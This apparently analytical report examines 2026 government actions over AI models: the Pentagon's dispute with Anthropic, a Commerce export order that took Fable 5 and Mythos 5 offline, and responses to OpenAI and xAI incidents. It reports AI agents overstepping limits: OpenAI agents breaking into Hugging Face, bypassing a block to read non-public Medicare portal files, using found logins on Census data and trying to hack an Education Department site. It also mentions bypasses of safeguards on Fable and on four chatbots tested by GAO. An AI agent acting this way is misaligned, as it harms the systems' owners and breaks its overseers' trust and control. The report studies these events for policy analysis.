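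Whether they contradict each other depends on the risk in question. They do not if the department feared that Claude would refuse an important task. A refusal does the most harm when the military has no other model, so a supplier is riskier when it is indispensable. Either forcing Anthropic to remove its limits or replacing Claude would have addressed that fear directly.

The threats do conflict if the department feared sabotage, because no sensible customer would force a suspected saboteur to keep delivering software. Michael's behaviour also suggests that he did not expect sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the only change he still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with", which might settle a dispute about surveillance but wouldn't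 protect the department from sabotage.

The critics are therefore right about the sabotage claim but wrong that a government can never consistently call a supplier both risky and essential. The contradiction hurt the government's case more in California, where the law required an adversary, than in the D.C. Circuit, which needed only a risk that Claude would not do what the military asked.

### What a provider risks by acting first

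None of these rulings concerned a provider that withdraws a model because the model has become dangerous. The analysis below is an inference from the D.C. Circuit's interpretation, which the full court may still overturn.

Such a provider could be excluded. FASCSA covers manipulating a product's "distribution", "maintenance" or "retirement" so as to "deny" its use, and withdrawing a model fits those words at least as well as training it to refuse tasks. The provider's concern for safety would not be a defence, because the majority held that motive doesn't matter.

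Suppose a provider discovers that outsiders can trick its model into revealing military plans. If staff use the model through the provider's servers, the provider can switch it off. On a classified network, the provider can't reach the installed copy, so it can only warn the department and offer a safer version. The department alone would decide whether to keep running the faulty model, and if it relied heavily on that model, the hesitation argument would apply in full. If the safer version refused some tasks that the old one performed, the department could reject it and might treat the refusals as a supply-chain risk.

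The threat of exclusion gives providers a reason to delay a restriction, narrow it or clear it with the department first. Consulting the department in advance would often be sensible, since a sudden withdrawal during a battle could kill people. The government's argument about lives is stronger in that case than it was against Anthropic, which had stated its limits openly and offered to help with a handover. But consultation would also give the customer that loses most from a shutdown some influence over when it happens.

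Officials would have little reason to punish a company for fixing a fault they also wanted fixed, especially if exclusion meant losing the repaired model. The risk to the provider is greatest when it believes the model is dangerous and the department disagrees. Explaining the danger in public might not help. A think tank aligned with Trump has already cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI in a brief against the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

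## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

Neither of the laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic could cut off private customers' access to Claude, but the Commerce Department found a way to do so under export law. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreigners. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use either model. The controls lasted 18 days.

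### From the launch to the letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent weeks before the launch looking for ways around Fable's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

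Before the week ended, another company, reportedly Amazon, told the administration that it had found one. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 12 June said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), immediately required the company to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the administration had contacted Anthropic that day. If this was the first contact about the problem, the company had less than a day to respond before the letter arrived.

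### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. New controls normally go through public notice and comment, but the Commerce Department can skip this by privately notifying a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent these letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

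The order covered every "foreign person" and took effect at once, so Anthropic couldn't drop a few named customers and keep selling to the rest, as a chipmaker that gets such a letter can. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American address or credit card would not have been enough, because the term includes a German on a work visa in Chicago but not a German with permanent residence. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so the only safe course was to disable both models for everyone.

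On paper the order applied only to foreigners, but it led to the model's withdrawal, and the administration probably didn't mind. By its own account, it had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model. The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

The order amounted to a withdrawal only because Anthropic didn't know who its users were. A provider that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. Providers now have a reason to build such checks, which would turn the next order of this kind into an ordinary export ban. Withdrawing a model this way also depends on the provider running it on its own servers, since Anthropic can't switch off the copies installed on classified networks.

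### Doubts about the legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two provisions behind the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used it before, according to an expert cited by Reuters. The other lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

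The rule on military intelligence is a poor basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Both provisions also raise the question of whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

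The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on large numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of its source code. The article argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a chatbot's answers an export.

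Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some of a model's outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology, which would justify blocking those outputs. To justify blocking every output to every foreigner, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted to do this.

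No court ruled on the order. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it. Suing might not have helped Anthropic much, because the injunction in its California case against the Pentagon came 17 days after filing, about as long as these controls lasted. A government order can therefore keep a model offline for a short time, even on weak legal grounds, if the provider complies.

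A longer or broader order would be harder to defend. Export law deals with who receives a technology, so it is a poor tool against a model that is dangerous when Americans use it, such as one that misidentifies targets in the military's own software. It also does not clearly allow the government to stop a company's American staff from training a new model. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) reports that the department had issued a formal rule on remote access by mid-November 2026, but that rule restricts China's use of advanced computing power.

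### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass of Fable's safeguards let people operate "a cyber weapon", and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials had a separate worry about Mythos because they thought Anthropic had given it to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry fits export law much better than a complaint about safeguards does.

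Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The company accepted that no safeguard is perfect and that someone would probably find a much broader way around Fable's eventually. But it argued that requiring every developer to recall models over narrow weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

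Amazon's reported role makes the warning more credible, since an investor in Anthropic had little to gain from exaggerating. Anthropic also found a weakness to fix. According to The Free Press Journal, the company says its new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But it adds that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why hundreds of millions of people had to lose access to the model while Anthropic improved them. The weakness was probably real but modest, although the supporting test results come from Anthropic.

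Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed that evaluation to the same testing centre. If the centre had reached an alarming conclusion by 12 June, it is unclear why it later praised the old safeguards.

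### Customers without the models

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that developers' automated work had stopped partway through tasks and that companies were rushing to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Some companies had already seen how much work they could save with the models. In an early test publicised by Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months.

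Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). This is hard to believe, since the model had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. A company seeking an injunction has to claim irreparable harm. Legion's lesser complaint, that it would fall behind competitors while its engineers were held up, is more convincing.

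The order may have done more lasting damage to buyers' confidence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would now expect the government to cut off future models from OpenAI and Google too. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argued in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on products such as night-vision equipment and encryption had encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop their own versions. He also doubted that a technical fix would ever be permanent.

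CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, pointed out that cyber defenders also lost a useful tool. Among them were NSA analysts who had been using Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos too, according to an official's account relayed by Defense One. The analysts lost the model because Anthropic had withdrawn it from everyone, though a licence rule for foreigners didn't require cutting off NSA analysts, who are American citizens.

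### Who got the models back first

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

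| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Older Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Selected organisations | General public | Available |
| 12–26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Available |
| 26–30 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | Off for all customers | Available |
| From 1 July | Access restored | General public | Available |

The department did not name the organisations or give the criteria for choosing them, according to GovConWire. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The NSA is an obvious candidate, but the department has not confirmed its inclusion.

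It is also unclear what the agencies said to get the model back, though several had wanted Mythos for months. In late April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described agencies across the government as "clamoring" for it. The NSA wanted it for a more specific reason. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved supplying it.

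If that is right, the NSA couldn't have solved its problem by contracting with another company, because it would have needed new hardware first. This is a stronger dependence than preferring one chatbot. But the argument was about getting Mythos in general, and the NSA may have been able to keep using earlier versions during the June order.

The government restored Mythos 5 before the less powerful model, but this is poor evidence that it put itself first, since its agencies regained access at the same time as private companies. The agencies' demand for Mythos might explain the sequence, but safety explains it equally well. Officials could vet 100 institutions but not the public, so returning the more powerful model first made sense if they feared who might use it rather than what it could do in anyone's hands. Defenders also needed Mythos to find flaws in their systems, and officials had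 said that the lockdown should last until the government's own systems were stronger.

Fable 5 took a few days longer. On 27 June Axios reported that other agencies had judged it safe, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. The Pentagon therefore had a say in whether the public could use Fable 5 while it was removing Claude from its own systems. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the US government lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Both models were back the next day.

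### The request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. The company said this should not become the normal way to release a model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to DW.

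The request was much milder than the order to Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had. It was nominally voluntary, like the procedure in an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models in an evening. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's procedure.

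### What the government gave up

The government acted against one of the country's leading AI companies within days of a warning, before anyone had reported an attack that exploited the weakness. It also accepted that part of the NSA would lose a tool its analysts were using. A government generally reluctant to interrupt frontier AI providers would not have issued the order.

The order cost the agencies little, however. Few could have bought, tested and accredited a model in three days, and the Claude models already in their systems kept running. Their loss, *C*, was only the difference between the new models and the old ones. Suppose an agency gets 1 unit of work a day from an older model and 1.2 from its successor. Losing only the successor for 18 days costs

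0.2 × 18 = 3.6 units,

while losing both, with no other provider to step in, costs

1.2 × 18 = 21.6 units.

If the possible harm, *H*, is 100, the government would withdraw the successor once it put the chance of harm above 3.6%, but would withdraw both models only above 21.6%. The lower threshold applied to the June order.

The agencies with the most to lose also had no formal say in the order. Kessler said it had not gone through an interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter. The threshold formula treats the government as a single decision-maker, but the Commerce Department could issue this order without bearing the NSA's loss in its own budget. A government may therefore withdraw a model that its agencies depend on heavily if the department with the power to do so hardly uses it.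 If the stakes were higher, the dependent agencies would probably take their objections to the White House.

Hostility to Anthropic may also have made officials more willing to issue the order. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that the order was only a punishment, since officials were on much better terms with that company, but they may still have been quicker to compel Anthropic.

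A model is easiest to withdraw in its first few days, before agencies have built anything on it. Some faults are found only after months of use, and by then an agency may have accredited the model, connected it to its databases and retired the previous version. If the fault comes from a training method that a provider uses for all its models, the older versions may have it too. In June nobody asked for the older Claude models to be taken offline, but an order to do so would have included the ones that the Department of Health and Human Services later called "vital".

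## How government customers responded to incidents at OpenAI and xAI

In June 2026, the US government took two Anthropic models offline over a weakness before anyone had reported an attack that exploited it. The next month, AI agents at OpenAI (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems. The government didn't order OpenAI to withdraw anything, and over the following two months it gave its staff access to more of OpenAI's models and to xAI's Grok, which had caused two public scandals.

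### What OpenAI's agents did

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI attributed the attack to two of its most capable models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was still the most severe event the company had seen, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

OpenAI then searched its records of earlier training and testing. It found that in June one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. When the agent was denied access to some information, it got around the block and read files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

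The incidents on American government sites, which became public on 25 September, were milder. One agent used login details it had found online to collect Census Bureau data that was already public, and others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an internet forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions like these.

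The agents were working in OpenAI's own training and testing, so dropping OpenAI as a supplier would have done little to stop them. An agency that cancelled ChatGPT would have lost the tool and been no safer from an agent running on OpenAI's research computers. A withdrawal order would have affected only OpenAI's customers. To stop the agents, a government would have had to halt the research or disconnect it from the internet. The research and the products do overlap, however, since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack belonged to the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI also sells.

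### Inquiries and purchases

The table sets the official responses beside what the US government bought, or opened to its staff, in the same months.

| Month in 2026 | Official responses | US purchases and new access |
|---|---|---|
| July | Warning to vendors that are slow to fix security flaws; bill in Congress on kill switches for AI models | – |
| August | – | 4 August: GPT-5.6 opens to federal agencies; 31 August: ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil |
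| September | Early September: Senate inquiry; 24 September: Australian taskforce; 29 September: White House accord, and Trump's vow not to "stifle" AI; 30 September: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry | 10 September: GSA announces a new ChatGPT agreement |
| October | 6 October: Australian parliamentary hearing | 1 October: the new ChatGPT agreement begins |
| November | Australia accepts the findings of its review and plans a law for 2027 | GSA's price list still offers ChatGPT at a discount |

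Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. In late July, he responded to the Hugging Face attack by telling vendors that are slow to patch their software to stay out of government. His warning did not cover companies whose agents carry out attacks. Less than two weeks later, agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a FedRAMP-approved version of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026).

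The Pentagon had planned to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil long before the attack. Work on the military version began in February, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In June, an OpenAI manager expected to announce the launch in early July, Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*. The launch came almost two months late. The attack may have contributed to the delay, but the target date had probably passed before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

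One defense official who spoke about the launch told Nextgov/FCW that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". Another told Vincent that the department wanted to deploy new capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt".

GSA announced its new agreement with OpenAI on 10 September. Its administrator, Edward Forst, called it "a secure, governmentwide framework". GSA didn't mention the Hugging Face attack in its announcement, although the attack was already public. Less than a day earlier, OpenAI had emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach. GSA may not have known about that breach or about the agents on American government sites. OpenAI said on 25 September only that it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks". GSA kept the agreement after these other incidents became public.

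Congress and regulators moved more slowly than government customers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September, an official at the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If so, the inquiry can't have been a response to the attack.

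On 29 September, four days after the news about the government websites, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI had said it supported calls for a slowdown, so it was publicly more willing to slow down than its largest government customer.

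As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Australian government appears to have banned its own use of OpenAI's models, suspended a contract with the company or ordered it to withdraw a model. A quieter reaction would be hard to see from outside, because the new GSA agreement has no minimum order and an agency that lost confidence in ChatGPT could use it less. GAO's chief scientist did predict in November that federal AI use would slow, but according to ExecutiveGov the predicted slowdown has to do with cost, not safety.

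### Did OpenAI's pauses affect government users?

OpenAI stopped some of its own work after the attack. The company said it first paused research cluster runs that let its frontier models execute code. In August it announced a two-week break in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models "intended for deployment". It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

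Government users didn't need an exemption from either pause, because both covered only OpenAI's research. Agencies got GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Mil while the company was tightening its security. Customers elsewhere also kept their service. The technology site tbreak told readers in the United Arab Emirates that the August pause covered training and that OpenAI's local service would keep running.

A third pause, in late September, is harder to interpret. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "Inference" means running a model, so the pause could cover a customer's request for ChatGPT to search the web. News agencies understood it as a pause in training, and no federal agency appears to have reported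 losing access to a tool.

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Government users had to wait for Astra like other users, but they kept the access they already had.

As the August pause illustrates, a halt to training alone harms agencies little at first, but one lasting a year or more would deprive them of better models.

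OpenAI has since required its staff to pause a training run or test immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm, Forlini (2026) reports. That is much faster than the seven months the Pentagon needed to remove Claude, but the rule doesn't apply to models that agencies are using. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

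### Australia's response

Australia suffered a more serious breach than any US agency, and found out late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, only on 10 September. The agency took the portal offline five days later. In total, it took

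54 + 29 + 5 = 88 days

from the breach to the shutdown, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days without telling the government. During that time Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet Altman and discuss working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. He apparently heard nothing about the breach.

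The threshold formula assumes that a government has some estimate of the danger. Australia had none for almost three months. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. That email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days.

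Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon apologised and suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites from AI agents.

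In November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its review. AI companies will have to report such incidents immediately, and a new regulator will be able to test models and impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The measures go much further than the White House accord because they will be binding, but none of them currently stops a model.

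Dependence is a poor explanation for Australia's restraint, since its agencies seem to have used OpenAI's models lightly. By July 2025 selected agencies had access to GPT-4o on servers in Australia, according to iTnews' *Gov quietly launches onshore instance of GPT-4o for APS*. About 300 staff at the Department of Veterans' Affairs were also testing a chatbot that finds policy documents (iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff*). Use may have grown, but agencies could probably do without either tool for a few weeks.

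Banning these tools would also have done nothing about the agent that entered Medicare's portal, because neither tool was connected to it. Australia could not stop OpenAI's research in California. It was also trying to attract investment from American AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it had a reason to prefer new rules to a confrontation.

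### Grok's scandals and the government's purchases

In July 2025, after an update, Grok produced racist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A week later, the Defense Department awarded xAI its contract for up to $200 million, and GSA added the company to its purchasing schedule.

*Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) quotes both agencies' replies. The department said it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies. GSA welcomed "all American companies and models who abide by our terms and conditions". Neither reply mentioned the posts. The department was awarding similar contracts to Anthropic and Google the same day and had probably settled the list before the scandal. But it could have delayed xAI's award for a few weeks with almost no downside.

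Hegseth announced Grok's addition to GenAI.mil in January 2026, at an event held by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to BGR, Musk was then facing a backlash because Grok had generated many sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and the images had spread on his social network X. The department also agreed to use xAI's models on classified networks after its break with Anthropic in February.

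Grok became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August, more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement. The scandal probably explains little of this delay, because ChatGPT took almost as long without a similar scandal.

The Defense Department didn't depend on Grok when it made any of these decisions. In July 2025 it had hardly used the model, and in January 2026 GenAI.mil was running on Gemini. The department came to depend on Grok somewhat after it became one of the replacements for Claude in Maven. That could make the department reluctant to remove Grok today, but it can't explain why the department adopted it earlier.

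Political ties are a more natural explanation, although in June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel all government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded by suggesting that he would retire SpaceX's Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. xAI still got its contract a month later. By then it employed Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff, and she promoted its government business online. The government may also have wanted to avoid another quarrel with Musk in order to protect its access to space, rather than its access to xAI's chatbot.

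### Why no government ordered a shutdown

Officials mostly explained their calm by saying that OpenAI's agents had done little harm. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach's impact "low". Marles called its effect "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In the United States, the SEC knew of no access to private data, the Commerce Department said the Census data was public, and the Education Department found no effect on its systems.

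These statements are believable, but the agencies were also describing weaknesses in their own websites. The Australian documents show that Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". The statements don't cover the Hugging Face incident, which was the worst. Officials were also rating the damage already done, whereas *H* in the threshold formula is the damage that could come next. For example, an agent that gets around a block to find health statistics might do the same at a hospital.

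If dependence affected how government customers responded, it affected the Pentagon most. The Pentagon was trying to remove Claude by early September, and its main replacements in Maven were ChatGPT and Grok. An order that also removed OpenAI's models in July or August would have left it with fewer substitutes while it was still carrying out its own order to replace Claude. No public document shows that officials considered this, and it would have mattered only if they had contemplated an order that covered their own systems.

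Trump and defence officials have cited rivalry with China as a reason for refusing to slow the whole industry. The rivalry explains less well why the government spared OpenAI in particular, because it was just as intense in June, when the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's best models offline.

The difference in treatment suggests that politics played a part. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic and on good terms with OpenAI. It ordered Anthropic to restrict its models over a weakness but asked OpenAI to limit a release, and it issued no order when OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. However, the export rule behind the June order allowed the government to cut off customers but did not clearly allow it to stop a company's own American staff from running tests. The administration might therefore have issued no order to Anthropic either if Anthropic's agents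 had carried out the attack.

A later GAO test also suggests that safety findings alone don't lead to orders. In spring 2026, GAO investigators got around the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours each and obtained information that could help with an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO judged the plans largely viable. After GAO published the results in November, Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, promised an early hearing and called for legislation. An order against every model with this fault would have removed all four, leaving agencies with few substitutes.

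Trust in the companies is the hardest explanation to test. OpenAI had paused the riskiest work before officials could have drafted an order, so an order would have prevented less. The accord fits this explanation because it leaves the controls to the companies. But no American official appears to have named OpenAI's pauses as the reason for not acting, and GSA didn't make its September agreement conditional on them.

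The record is clear enough to dismiss operational dependence as an explanation for the purchases of Grok and for Australia's response, but not for the US government's decision not to act against OpenAI. Low reported harm, good relations with the company, the race with China, reliance on OpenAI's own pauses and the Pentagon's need for a replacement for Claude all favored inaction, and the government has not published how it weighed them.

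## Governments that depend on foreign providers

After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government could take the portal offline but could not stop the research in California that had produced the agent. Most governments are in a similar position because they get their frontier models from foreign companies, usually American ones, that they cannot shut down. Those companies, or the US government, can also cut off a foreign government's access.

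### What a customer abroad can stop

A government can ban its own agencies and contractors from using a foreign model as easily as a domestic one. But an order to withdraw the model would apply only to customers inside its borders, and the government can't impose a general halt on a company that trains and runs its models elsewhere. At most, it can fine the company's local business or shut the company out of its market, which is a serious threat from the European Union but a weak one from a small country.

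This changes the threshold formula in two ways. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the government's order can prevent, since the model keeps running in other countries. Let *q* be the chance that the provider or its home state responds by cutting the country off from other services, and *L* the extra loss if that happens. The government then acts when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C* + *q* × *L*.

Take the earlier invented values of 100 for *H* and 1 for *C*. A government that can stop the model everywhere acts above 1%. One whose order prevents only a tenth of the harm acts above 10%, even if it has no fear of retaliation. If it also sees a 20% chance of losing another 20 units, its threshold becomes

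(1 + 0.2 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 50%.

A foreign government that does not act may therefore fear being cut off, or it may have concluded that its order would achieve little.

### The allies in June 2026

Allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning on 12 June, when an order from the US Commerce Department took both models offline. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). No allied ministry seems to have reported that its work stopped, probably because the models were only three days old.

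Politicians reacted mainly to learning that this could happen at all. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Commission objected that security measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

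The partial reopening two weeks later, however, covered only American institutions and, as Mayer Brown (2026) notes, their foreign employees. A German engineer at one of these institutions could therefore use the model again before the German government could. The allies had to wait until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless found the episode somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. Anthropic had been unable to cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too, so the United States shared the harm. But that protection had weakened by September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, which excluded foreigners without taking anything away from American customers.

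### Britain's testers lose access

Britain's AI Security Institute was among those left out. It tests new models for dangerous abilities before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Anthropic had never excluded it from this testing before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, but nobody confirmed this. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

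By 25 September there were reports that the institute would not get to test new OpenAI models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Trump administration had told both companies to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

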